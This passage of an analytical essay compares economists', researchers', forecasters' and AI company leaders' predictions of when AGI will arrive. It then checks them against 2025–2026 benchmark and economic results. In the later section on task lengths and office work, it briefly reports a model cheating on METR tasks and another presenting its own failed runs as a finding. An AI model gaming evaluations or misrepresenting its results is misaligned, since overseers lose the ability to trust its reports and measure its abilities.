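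AI researchers' opinions about policy are a poor guide to when they expect AGI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher might favour this because they think AGI is close, or because existing systems already seem dangerous enough.

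### Metaculus and company leaders

Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner. As of February 2026, about 1,800 of them put the first general AI system in August 2032. To count, a single system must pass as human in conversation with a judge who is trying to expose it, assemble a model car from instructions, show expertise in many subjects and explain what it is doing.

The Metaculus date moved a long way before ChatGPT and its successors had affected the economy much, and it has hardly moved since. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*, users in 2023 expected this kind of AGI in October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. After three more years of rapid progress in software, the forecast is about ten months later than it was in 2023. The car requirement may be part of the reason, as robots have advanced more slowly than language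 models.

The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. Murphy and colleagues collected some of their statements from around the start of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. He shortened this to two or three years in 2026, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, without mentioning occupations or cost.

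News reports often turn such views into statements about what might happen. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts say superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive as soon as 2027. Someone who gives this a 5 percent chance can agree and still have a median date in the 2050s. Hassabis's "two or three years", by contrast, was when he expected AGI to arrive.

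### Which dates can be compared

The table puts these forecasts side by side. The economists' row contains a probability because LEAP's published summary has no date for them.

| Group | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Median or stated date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists on LEAP | Feb–Mar 2026 | The rapid scenario best matches the world at the end of 2030 | 20% probability | Karger and colleagues |
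| All LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall | Forecasting Research Institute; overall date calculated above |
| Superforecasters on LEAP | Apr–May 2026 | Same as above | 2047 if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
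| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| Metaculus users | Feb 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a robotics test | Aug 2032 | Metaculus |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028–2029 | Kanchwala |
| Sam Altman | Jan 2025 | "AGI", not defined further | By Jan 2029 | Murphy and colleagues |
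| Dario Amodei | Jan 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Murphy and colleagues |

Only LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same question about AGI's date at the same time. Their medians differ by three years, which is small compared with the 26 years between the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles.

The researchers' 2047 should be compared with the LEAP experts' 2057, not their 2050, because it already allows for the possibility that AGI never comes. The researchers' date is ten years earlier even though their definition was harder to meet, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. AI researchers in 2023 may have been more optimistic than LEAP's experts in 2026. But differences in wording could easily produce a ten-year gap, since the same researchers' date moved by 69 years when the question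 mentioned occupations rather than tasks. LEAP's definition mentions both, and its requirement of success in "every" occupation may have pushed answers later.

Different definitions of AGI probably explain much of the gap between the LEAP and Metaculus forecasts. A system could pass an examination, hold a conversation and build a model car without being able to run an audit or manage a hospital ward for a month. LEAP's definition requires AGI to do both jobs, except for the physical tasks, better than most people who do them now.

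Differences in definition explain much less of the gap between LEAP and the company leaders. Amodei described AI that is better than almost everyone at almost everything, which is about as demanding as LEAP's definition, apart from LEAP's cost limit and vote. He expected it by 2027, while LEAP's median answers imply only about a 20 percent chance by 2039. Different wording alone could hardly produce so large a gap. On the evidence from LEAP, economists are on the same side of this disagreement as most computer scientists, most policy researchers and even most of the company staff who answered.

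### Who answers

The company staff on LEAP may not be typical of their industry. The institute approached 1,640 people as industry professionals, and 57 of them (3.5 percent) took part in the early surveys, compared with 8.5 percent of the economists it approached. People at the leading AI laboratories made up 18 percent of the experts on the institute's original list but only 8 percent of those who answered. If the staff who expect AGI soonest are also too busy working on it to answer a monthly survey, LEAP will understate the difference between the industry's views and those of economists.

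Another imbalance probably works in the opposite direction. Among LEAP's experts, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about powerful AI is common, compared with 14 percent of the people on the original list. Murphy and colleagues reduced this group's weight to match the list, and the overall results barely changed. They also adjusted for work at a top laboratory. As with the survey of economists, though, weighting cannot correct for an interest in AI that nobody measured.

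Surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem, since people who choose to work on AI may be unusually hopeful about it, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and a commenter on titotal's article argues that many of them belong to online communities where belief in early AGI is strong. Company leaders are the most selected group, since they have staked their careers on AI, and predicting a short timeline helps them raise money and recruit staff. But they also see new models before anyone else, so their forecasts may contain information that outsiders lack.

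The main question is how closely economists who study AI resemble the rest of the profession. LEAP recruited many of its economists through their work on AI, whereas most of those in Karger and colleagues' survey study growth and technology more generally. LEAP's economists gave higher odds of rapid progress. The later date of the LEAP survey may partly explain this, since company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters also gave higher odds there. If the rest of the gap comes from specialising in AI, economists as a whole have longer timelines than those on LEAP, and the close agreement between professions holds only for economists who already work on AI.

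## What individual economists have said about when AGI will arrive

Few well-known economists have published a date for AGI, and even fewer have given a probability with it. More often they say that AGI is close enough to prepare for, or that its date matters less than what firms do with the technology. Their statements still usefully supplement the surveys, because the economists explain their reasoning at length and readers can compare it with their earlier views.

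### Herbert Simon and Robin Hanson

Herbert Simon made one of the earliest and boldest forecasts in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), where he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, was a founder of AI research. He and Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic, and he saw no difference in kind between what those programs did and human thought. His standard was as demanding as any used today, since it covered physical work as well as office work.

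Simon expected that people would still have work in 1985 because of comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they are relatively good at, even if someone else is better at everything. He thought workers would keep manual jobs in irregular surroundings and service jobs that depend on meeting face to face.

Robin Hanson of George Mason University arrived at a much later date by asking experienced AI researchers he met how much progress they had seen in their own subfields. He reported in a 2012 blog post, and again in *The Age of Em* (2016), that they typically said their subfield had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in 20 years, without speeding up noticeably. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

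Hanson's method assumes a constant rate of progress, and the result changes greatly if the rate changes. Suppose a subfield had covered 10 percent of the distance to human ability by 2012 and its pace then doubled every ten years. It would reach human ability around 2050, the same year as the median expert forecast on LEAP. Hanson also expected engineers to copy human brains into computers, perhaps within a century. He thought these copies might take over human work, and they would count as AGI by most definitions.

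### Tyler Cowen on o3

Tyler Cowen, also of George Mason, thinks AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on 16 April 2025, he wrote in the Marginal Revolution post *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He offered no formal definition, but told readers to ask the model lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

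Cowen gave examples of such questions in a second post, *A note on o3 and AGI* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). They included why early paintings by the artist David Burliuk sell for more than late ones and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He thought o3 beat human experts on a vast range of such questions, though he conceded that it made mistakes and that simple questions could trick it. He did not mind if others refused to call it AGI.

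But answering hard questions is only part of most jobs, and a year after o3's release the median expert on LEAP still did not expect AI to meet the panel's stricter definition until 2050. In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) called Cowen's argument "half-assed" and complained that he gave little attention to sceptics, including the economists Daron Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Brad DeLong.

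Cowen gives an early date for AGI but has low expectations of what it will do. He wrote in the first post that AGI "is not much of a social event per se", because people would need a long time to learn to use it properly. Two months earlier, he had argued in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that much of the economy consists of slow-moving sectors, many of them run or subsidised by government, that would take a long time to adopt AI. He seems to have kept this view. In a keynote summarised in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he said AI would raise growth only from about 2 to 2.5 percent a year.

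### Economists who plan for AGI within twenty years

Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia comes closest to accepting the AI companies' dates. In a September 2025 interview (Sablik 2025, *Anton Korinek*), he used OpenAI's definition of AGI, an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and pointed out that this includes physical work. He thought AGI might take a little longer than the companies expected, but his best guess was that "they're not too wrong about the timelines they're publicly announcing". Company leaders' dates at the time ranged from 2026 to about 2035, so his guess suggests AGI will arrive by the mid-2030s.

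Korinek's expectations for his children suggest a similar date. He told Sablik that he and his wife were "highly doubtful" that their children, then aged 8 and 10, would be able to graduate at about 22 and enter the labour market in the usual way. They will reach that age in about 2037 and 2039. If AGI is the main reason for his doubt, Korinek must think it more likely than not to arrive by the late 2030s, whereas the median LEAP answers imply only about a 20 percent chance by 2039.

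Korinek has also shortened his timeline. He told Sablik that he became interested in AI because the brain is a complicated neural network, so artificial networks might eventually do everything brains do. In 2015 he expected AI to become very powerful within a couple of decades. In September 2022 he saw a demonstration of a modern chatbot, found it "truly shocking", and concluded that powerful general-purpose systems would come much sooner.

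In slides for a June 2026 Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) wrote that AI "could soon outperform humans across all cognitive tasks" once models can train better successors, but he gave no year. In an earlier talk, according to UVA Darden, he used "soon" to mean two to five years when speaking of AGI. If he meant the same in June 2026, he was referring to 2028 to 2031, though he wrote only that this "could" happen and did not forecast it. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that he also warned that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion of growth within three years. Those three years begin when the research is automated, so he gave no date for AGI there either.

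Korinek is unsure when AGI will arrive, so he recommends scenario planning. Governments would prepare a plan for each plausible speed of AI progress, including the fastest, and adopt the one that fits once they could see how quickly AI was advancing. A government could follow this advice even if it thought early AGI was unlikely, as long as it did not consider the chance negligible.

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford talks more about how fast AI is improving than about when it will reach a particular level. When he and three colleagues published an open letter on AI in July 2026, he said that capabilities were advancing far faster than economists' understanding of the consequences (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The letter looks ten years ahead, so he evidently thinks radical change within a decade is worth preparing for. It does not mention AGI and does not indicate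 when he expects it.

Charles Jones, also of Stanford (and not the Ben Jones who writes about bottlenecks to innovation), has approached the question through AI's dangers. At the September 2025 conference on transformative AI, he estimated how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Korinek told Sablik that Jones's figures exceeded 1 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion in the United States. Such an estimate depends on the probability of a catastrophe and does not require predicting when AGI will arrive, but few people would recommend spending so much on a danger they expected to be centuries away.

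### Economists who doubt a short timeline

Acemoglu, who teaches at MIT and won the Nobel Prize in 2024, is probably the best-known sceptic, largely because he estimated that AI would add little to productivity over ten years. In July 2026 he objected to AGI as a goal but gave no forecast. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes him calling the industry's focus on AGI "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". He wants companies to build AI that helps workers instead. Someone could make this argument because they think AGI is close, or because they think companies are wasting money on something decades away.

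Acemoglu, who once told Fortune that much of the discussion of AI and productivity was "brainless", nevertheless now says that recent advances have made him more concerned about near-term disruption, according to *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This shift in emphasis may not mean that his timeline for AGI has changed, since AI far short of AGI could disrupt many jobs. He has also long argued that firms can harm workers by automating tasks that machines do only slightly better.

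Krugman's doubts are about how quickly new technology affects the economy, so they are compatible with AGI arriving early. In a March 2023 New York Times column, he argued that AI might change everything but probably not very quickly, because businesses usually take a long time to work out how to use a new technology. By July 2026 he had signed Brynjolfsson's letter warning of change much faster than the Industrial Revolution. He may have become less confident that AI will spread slowly, or he may just think faster change is possible.

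In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto and his colleagues Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, which makes human judgement about how to use predictions more valuable. Economists can apply this theory to each new generation of AI without deciding when, or whether, one of them will be able to do all human work. Using it does not commit them to a long timeline either, since Agrawal was another of the letter's organisers.

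### The open letter of July 2026

Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, published "We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy" on 13 July 2026. More than 200 people had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios reported nearly 2,000 signatories.

The first of the letter's four sentences reads, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signatories warn that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, bringing both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. They call on economists, governments and the technology industry to start work immediately on understanding these changes, and to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

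People with very different opinions of AI signed it. Silicon Canals lists six Nobel laureates in economics (Acemoglu, Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz, Michael Spence, Simon Johnson and Ben Bernanke) and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Cowen also signed, as did Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to Barack Obama, and Gita Gopinath, formerly of the International Monetary Fund. Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, did not sign, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare for AI's*. In April he predicted that AGI would be like ten Industrial Revolutions at ten times the speed.

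Some signatories were more definite in their own statements. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that Bengio called it "highly plausible" that AI would drastically transform economies. Among other signatories, Spence cited high uncertainty about the size and timing of AI's effects, and Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog.

### What "may" commits a signatory to

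Signing this letter is weak evidence that someone expects AGI soon. The word "may" in the letter literally means only that an outcome is possible. Signatories also call for urgent preparation, so they must think the chance is large enough to justify preparing. But if preparation mostly means research, that chance could be quite small.

Two economists could sign in good faith with very different forecasts:

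- One thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI becomes radically more powerful by 2036, and a 30 percent chance that it then transforms the economy. The overall probability is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percent.
- The other gives probabilities of 90 and 80 percent, so the overall probability is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72 percent.

The ten-year period also applies only to AI's power. The letter gives no date by which the economy would change, and "vastly shorter" than the Industrial Revolution, which took several generations, could mean 5 years or 30. "Radically more powerful" AI also need not be AGI. An AI that could do every office job except those requiring years of experience with a client would be far more powerful than the systems of 2026 but would not meet LEAP's definition. The median LEAP expert, who expects AGI in 2050, could sign the letter without changing any forecast.

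These distinctions explain some surprising signatures, because an economist whose central forecast is modest growth can still see a small chance of something much larger. The economist Kling (2026), in *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, asks how Acemoglu could sign when he is known for the view that AI "does not amount to much". Cowen's signature is surprising for a similar reason, since half a percentage point of extra growth is nothing like an Industrial Revolution. The letter is incompatible with near-certainty that AI will have no dramatic effect, so it is informative that so many prominent economists signed it.

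### Who declined, and why

The economists who publicly refused to sign mostly objected to what the letter asks people to do. One of them, Andrew McAfee of MIT, who has worked with Brynjolfsson on technology and the economy for 15 years, thought it too cautious about AI. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee (2026) said he would use stronger wording than "may", and his own version of the letter begins by saying that AI is "likely" to become radically more powerful over the next ten years. He expects faster AI progress than Acemoglu, who signed. However, McAfee does not believe that AI will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030.

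McAfee mainly objected to the word "steer". He thinks governments should respond to AI's effects as they appear, not try to direct the technology before anyone knows what those effects are. The economics writer Noah Smith agreed, arguing on his blog, Noahpinion, that inventors cannot tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that AI would replace human radiologists within a few years, but hospitals went on to hire more of them. Smith also pointed out that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT.

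The employment figures support patience about policy but reveal little about AGI, because they reflect the AI that firms were using in 2026. Smith's suspicion of "steering" has more support, because Acemoglu wrote that he could not have signed the original version and had helped to revise it. Smith infers that the passage on steering was a condition of his signing, though Acemoglu has not said which words he changed.

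Smith also didn't want to endorse unspecified action, because people would associate him with whatever the organisers proposed next. DeLong called this "a very fair point" when he republished Smith (2026), *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution made a related criticism, mocking the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine.

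Korinek answers that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years, so a government that waits for certainty will act too late. If AGI is 25 years away, governments can watch its effects accumulate and respond as McAfee suggests, but if it is five years away, they might have to design a new tax system or a new form of income support before they have seen much evidence that they need one.

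### Economists who work for AI companies

Several of the economists who take short timelines most seriously have a financial or professional connection to the AI industry.

| Economist | Company | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Anton Korinek | Anthropic | Adviser from 2025; now on its staff, on leave from the University of Virginia |
| Charles Jones | Anthropic | Member of its economics team |
| Peter McCrory | Anthropic | Chief economist |
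| Zoë Hitzig | Anthropic | Joined from OpenAI to connect economic research with model training |
| Pascual Restrepo | Anthropic | Member of its economic advisory council |
| Ronnie Chatterji | OpenAI | On its staff |
| Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee | Workhelix | Co-founders; the company advises organisations on AI |

When Korinek's employer, Anthropic, announced the research institute he was joining, it linked the belief that extremely powerful AI "is coming far sooner than many think" to one of its core convictions. Korinek began his Bank of England slides with a disclaimer that the views were his own, based on research at the University of Virginia, and not necessarily Anthropic's.

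There is some reason to believe him. In 2015, several years before Anthropic existed, he already expected very powerful AI within a couple of decades. When he said in September 2025 that the companies were "not too wrong", he was on the ten-member advisory council described by Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, but had not yet joined the staff. His short timelines probably led to the job more than they resulted from it. What the public hears is still biased, because companies tend to hire economists who take their technology seriously and give them time and data to publish more.

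Silicon Canals says that people close to AI laboratories may have a clearer view of how fast the technology is improving, but that they also work for organisations with strong reasons to sell it quickly. It concludes that readers should not dismiss the letter for this reason, but that independent researchers need enough access to check the companies' claims.

People inside these companies expect more from AI than outsiders do. In the October 2026 survey by Sacher and colleagues, including Jones, Korinek and McCrory, 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Part of the second gap probably exists because many of the staff write software, which AI does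 particularly well. Because the survey compares staff with the public, it cannot show whether economists change their forecasts after joining an AI company.

Readers can check a company economist's model more easily than a personal judgement about when AGI will come. Tabarrok (2026) praises Korinek, Jones and their colleagues at Anthropic in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* for stating the assumptions behind their economic scenarios and letting readers change them. A sceptic can enter slower progress and see how the projected wages change. Korinek's guess that the companies are roughly right about AGI comes with no such assumptions, so its value depends much more on his judgement and independence.

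## How these forecasts have held up so far

It is too early to check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050, but the same forecasters also made shorter-term predictions, some of which can already be checked. AI has advanced faster than most experts expected, above all in mathematics. Its measured effect on the US economy is still small, as most economists predicted.

### Mathematics

In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 10 percent chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Murphy and colleagues report medians of 20 percent for 2030 and 60 percent for 2040, with little difference between economists and other experts. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025.

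By the end of November 2026, AI had solved or helped to solve three of the other six. One was Navier–Stokes, in September, and another was Yang–Mills, a problem about the forces between particles. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of the company's proof. The third was the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that support the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

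The Clay Institute is withholding its $1 million prize until mathematicians understand the Riemann proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The delay matters little here because LEAP's question was about solving a problem, not winning the prize.

A single surprise is weak evidence against a 10 percent forecast, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten. The result is more useful for comparing experts with each other. A quarter of them had given the outcome at least a 50 percent chance by 2030, and another quarter had given it 10 percent or less. The optimists thought it at least five times as likely as the doubters did, so the result should raise confidence in the optimists' view of AI and mathematics.

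The optimists often cited a January 2025 claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The DeepMind head's claim proved more accurate.

AI researchers made larger errors. Their median date of 2054 for a problem of this difficulty was 28 years too late. They had also been too cautious about much easier work. In the 2022 survey, they expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, but chatbots were doing so by 2023.

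LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of problems that typically take a specialist several hours, were also too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030, up from 19 percent when the panel answered. By October 2026 a model had scored 98 percent on Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That model would very probably score above 75 percent on the easier problems in the forecast, so the median forecast was at least four years too late.

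Some of this improvement may come from better questions. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, corrected or removed 42 percent of the problems in June 2026. Before then, a correct answer to a faulty problem could have been marked wrong, so even a perfect mathematician might have scored well below 100 percent on the version the panel had in mind.

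### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025.

| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
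| Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters were mostly people early in their careers in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents who expected this after 2030 predicted the test scores about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the group's success doesn't clearly support short timelines. People can agree about next year's test results but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the tests matter.

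Other groups did worse over longer periods. Experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests covering competition math, exam questions and long texts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a human expert. The curve gives the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed 50 or 80 percent of the time.

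When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, so more than four-fifths of the expected increase had occurred in under three weeks.

The experts' longer forecast, eight hours by 2030, implies a sharp slowdown. One LEAP panellist calculated in 2025 that METR's results implied a fourfold to tenfold improvement each year. Even at the fourfold rate, a record of 3.1 hours in May 2026 would pass eight hours in about January 2027. The median member of the public expected the record to reach eight hours in 2037.

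METR may not be able to tell when AI reaches eight hours, because it is running out of hard enough tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. Its result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust, and they probably refer to 50 percent success, so the May result is a better check on the panel's forecasts.

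### Whole pieces of work

AI does much worse when its work is judged like an employee's. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

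The mistakes were often errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Another model, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, made one that was unclear because it included too much information. The models did better at clearly defined work. One had become good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

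Newer models came closer a month later, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent. Averages like this can exaggerate how close AI is to working alone. For example, an AI that meets each of a task's ten requirements 95 percent of the time, independently, will meet all ten only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a person will have to check every result to find the failures.

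Results from freelance work show a similar gap. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes paid projects, from architecture to video, to a standard that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate has risen from 2.5 to 15.8 percent. The best agent still failed on about five projects out of six, though models have improved since.

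Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation, so they are weak evidence about work in nursing homes or law firms. But they are closer to LEAP's definition of AGI than a mathematics test is, because that definition covers every non-physical occupation. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest Anthropic model "almost" AGI, but only for intellectual tasks on a computer, and points out that this excludes most jobs.

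### Effects on the US economy

AI has so far added to American output mainly because companies are building data centres. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated in November that this construction had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Much of the money goes on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP. Furman put the total at about 0.6 percent when he included the extra spending that came with rising share prices.

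An earlier estimate by Furman amounts to about 0.6 percent of GDP, though it sounds much larger. In 2025 he suggested that the AI boom was responsible for roughly half of US growth in the first half of that year. An economy growing by 2.4 percent a year grows by 1.2 percent in six months, and half of that is 0.6 percent.

Neither estimate shows that AI makes workers more productive, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

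Businesses are adopting AI steadily but unevenly. A quarter of US businesses use it, including more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 16 percent of employees said they used AI at work every day, and 53 percent said they used it at least a few times a year.

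LEAP's forecast for the use of AI at work is still plausible. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours in 2030, compared with an estimated 4.1 percent in November 2024. Reaching 18 percent at a steady rate would take growth of about 27 percent a year, which would put the share near 7 percent in late 2026. For daily users alone to account for that 7 percent, they would have to use AI for about two-fifths of their working time. That seems high but possible, and less frequent users would account for part of the total.

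Sales of AI have grown much faster than forecasters expected. The people who predicted test scores for 2025 also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined revenue of $16 billion a year by December, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. According to Epoch AI, an outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. That revenue is about 0.1 percent of US GDP, so economists could be right about the whole economy even if enthusiasts underestimated the industry's growth.

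The figures fit the low forecasts of growth better than the high ones. In the "extreme" scenario that Korinek, Jones and colleagues modelled, annual growth reaches 15 percent by 2030. If growth rose to that level in equal yearly steps from 2.4 percent in 2025, it would gain about 2.5 percentage points in 2026. Furman's estimate for the whole boom is less than a quarter of that. The scenario remains possible because growth could still rise suddenly later in the decade, particularly if AI began to automate research.

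Economists' more moderate forecasts have barely been tested. Growth often varies by a percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, so a few years of data cannot show whether an economy is heading for 2.5 or 3.5 percent growth. The latest advances are also too recent to have had much effect, since a firm that started using a model in October 2026 will have changed little about its operations by December.

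### What the results imply for AGI forecasts

If AI has become more capable than economists expected while growth has stayed close to their forecasts, they probably overestimated how much AI of a given capability would raise growth in its first years. Economists who forecast modest growth because they doubted AI's abilities were therefore partly right for the wrong reason. Those who stressed slow adoption have a better record so far.

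Forecasts of AGI's date need a smaller correction than the mathematical results might suggest. The results on the Millennium problems and FrontierMath both reflect the same advances in mathematical reasoning, so they are not separate checks on the forecasts. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof and give the model feedback, which isn't possible for a marketing plan or a hospital's staffing. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reports that some people saw the Riemann proof as a possible beginning of superintelligence. But models released in the same months as these proofs failed Epoch's office tasks.

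Forecasts of the fastest progress have failed too. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single person by the end of 2025. Almost a year after that deadline, the best models could not design a chart as well as Epoch's staff. In March 2025 Anthropic expected AI to equal Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. AI has now produced results of that quality in mathematics, but nothing comparable in most other disciplines.

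Forecasters' revisions are another reason to think that some timelines are too long. Someone who makes full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Yet AI researchers brought their date for machines that can do every task forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and LEAP's members raised their estimates of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, where level 8 corresponds to electricity, experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Metaculus users, however, moved their date for AGI slightly later after 2023.

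It is also unclear how well accuracy over a few years predicts accuracy over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats this as an open question for periods of five to eight years, to be answered when forecasts for 2030 come due. AGI forecasts for 2050 look much further ahead.

The economists' own forecasts of AI's abilities are for the end of 2030, so nobody can score them yet. AI has already surpassed the slow scenario in mathematics, but judges in 2030 will also have to weigh its progress with driverless cars and household robots.

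## Near-term estimates that leave AGI out

The best-known estimates of AI's effect on productivity cover about ten years and give no date for AGI. They still depend on an assumption about its timing, because economists must assume how capable AI will be during those years to estimate how much work it will take over. Most have used the abilities of systems that researchers had already tested. That is reasonable if AI improves slowly or firms are slow to use better versions, but it rules out AGI within the decade without any argument about its timing.

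### Acemoglu's calculation

The most influential of these estimates is also one of the lowest. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculated that AI would raise American TFP by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. An earlier draft gave 0.71 percent, so both figures are cited.

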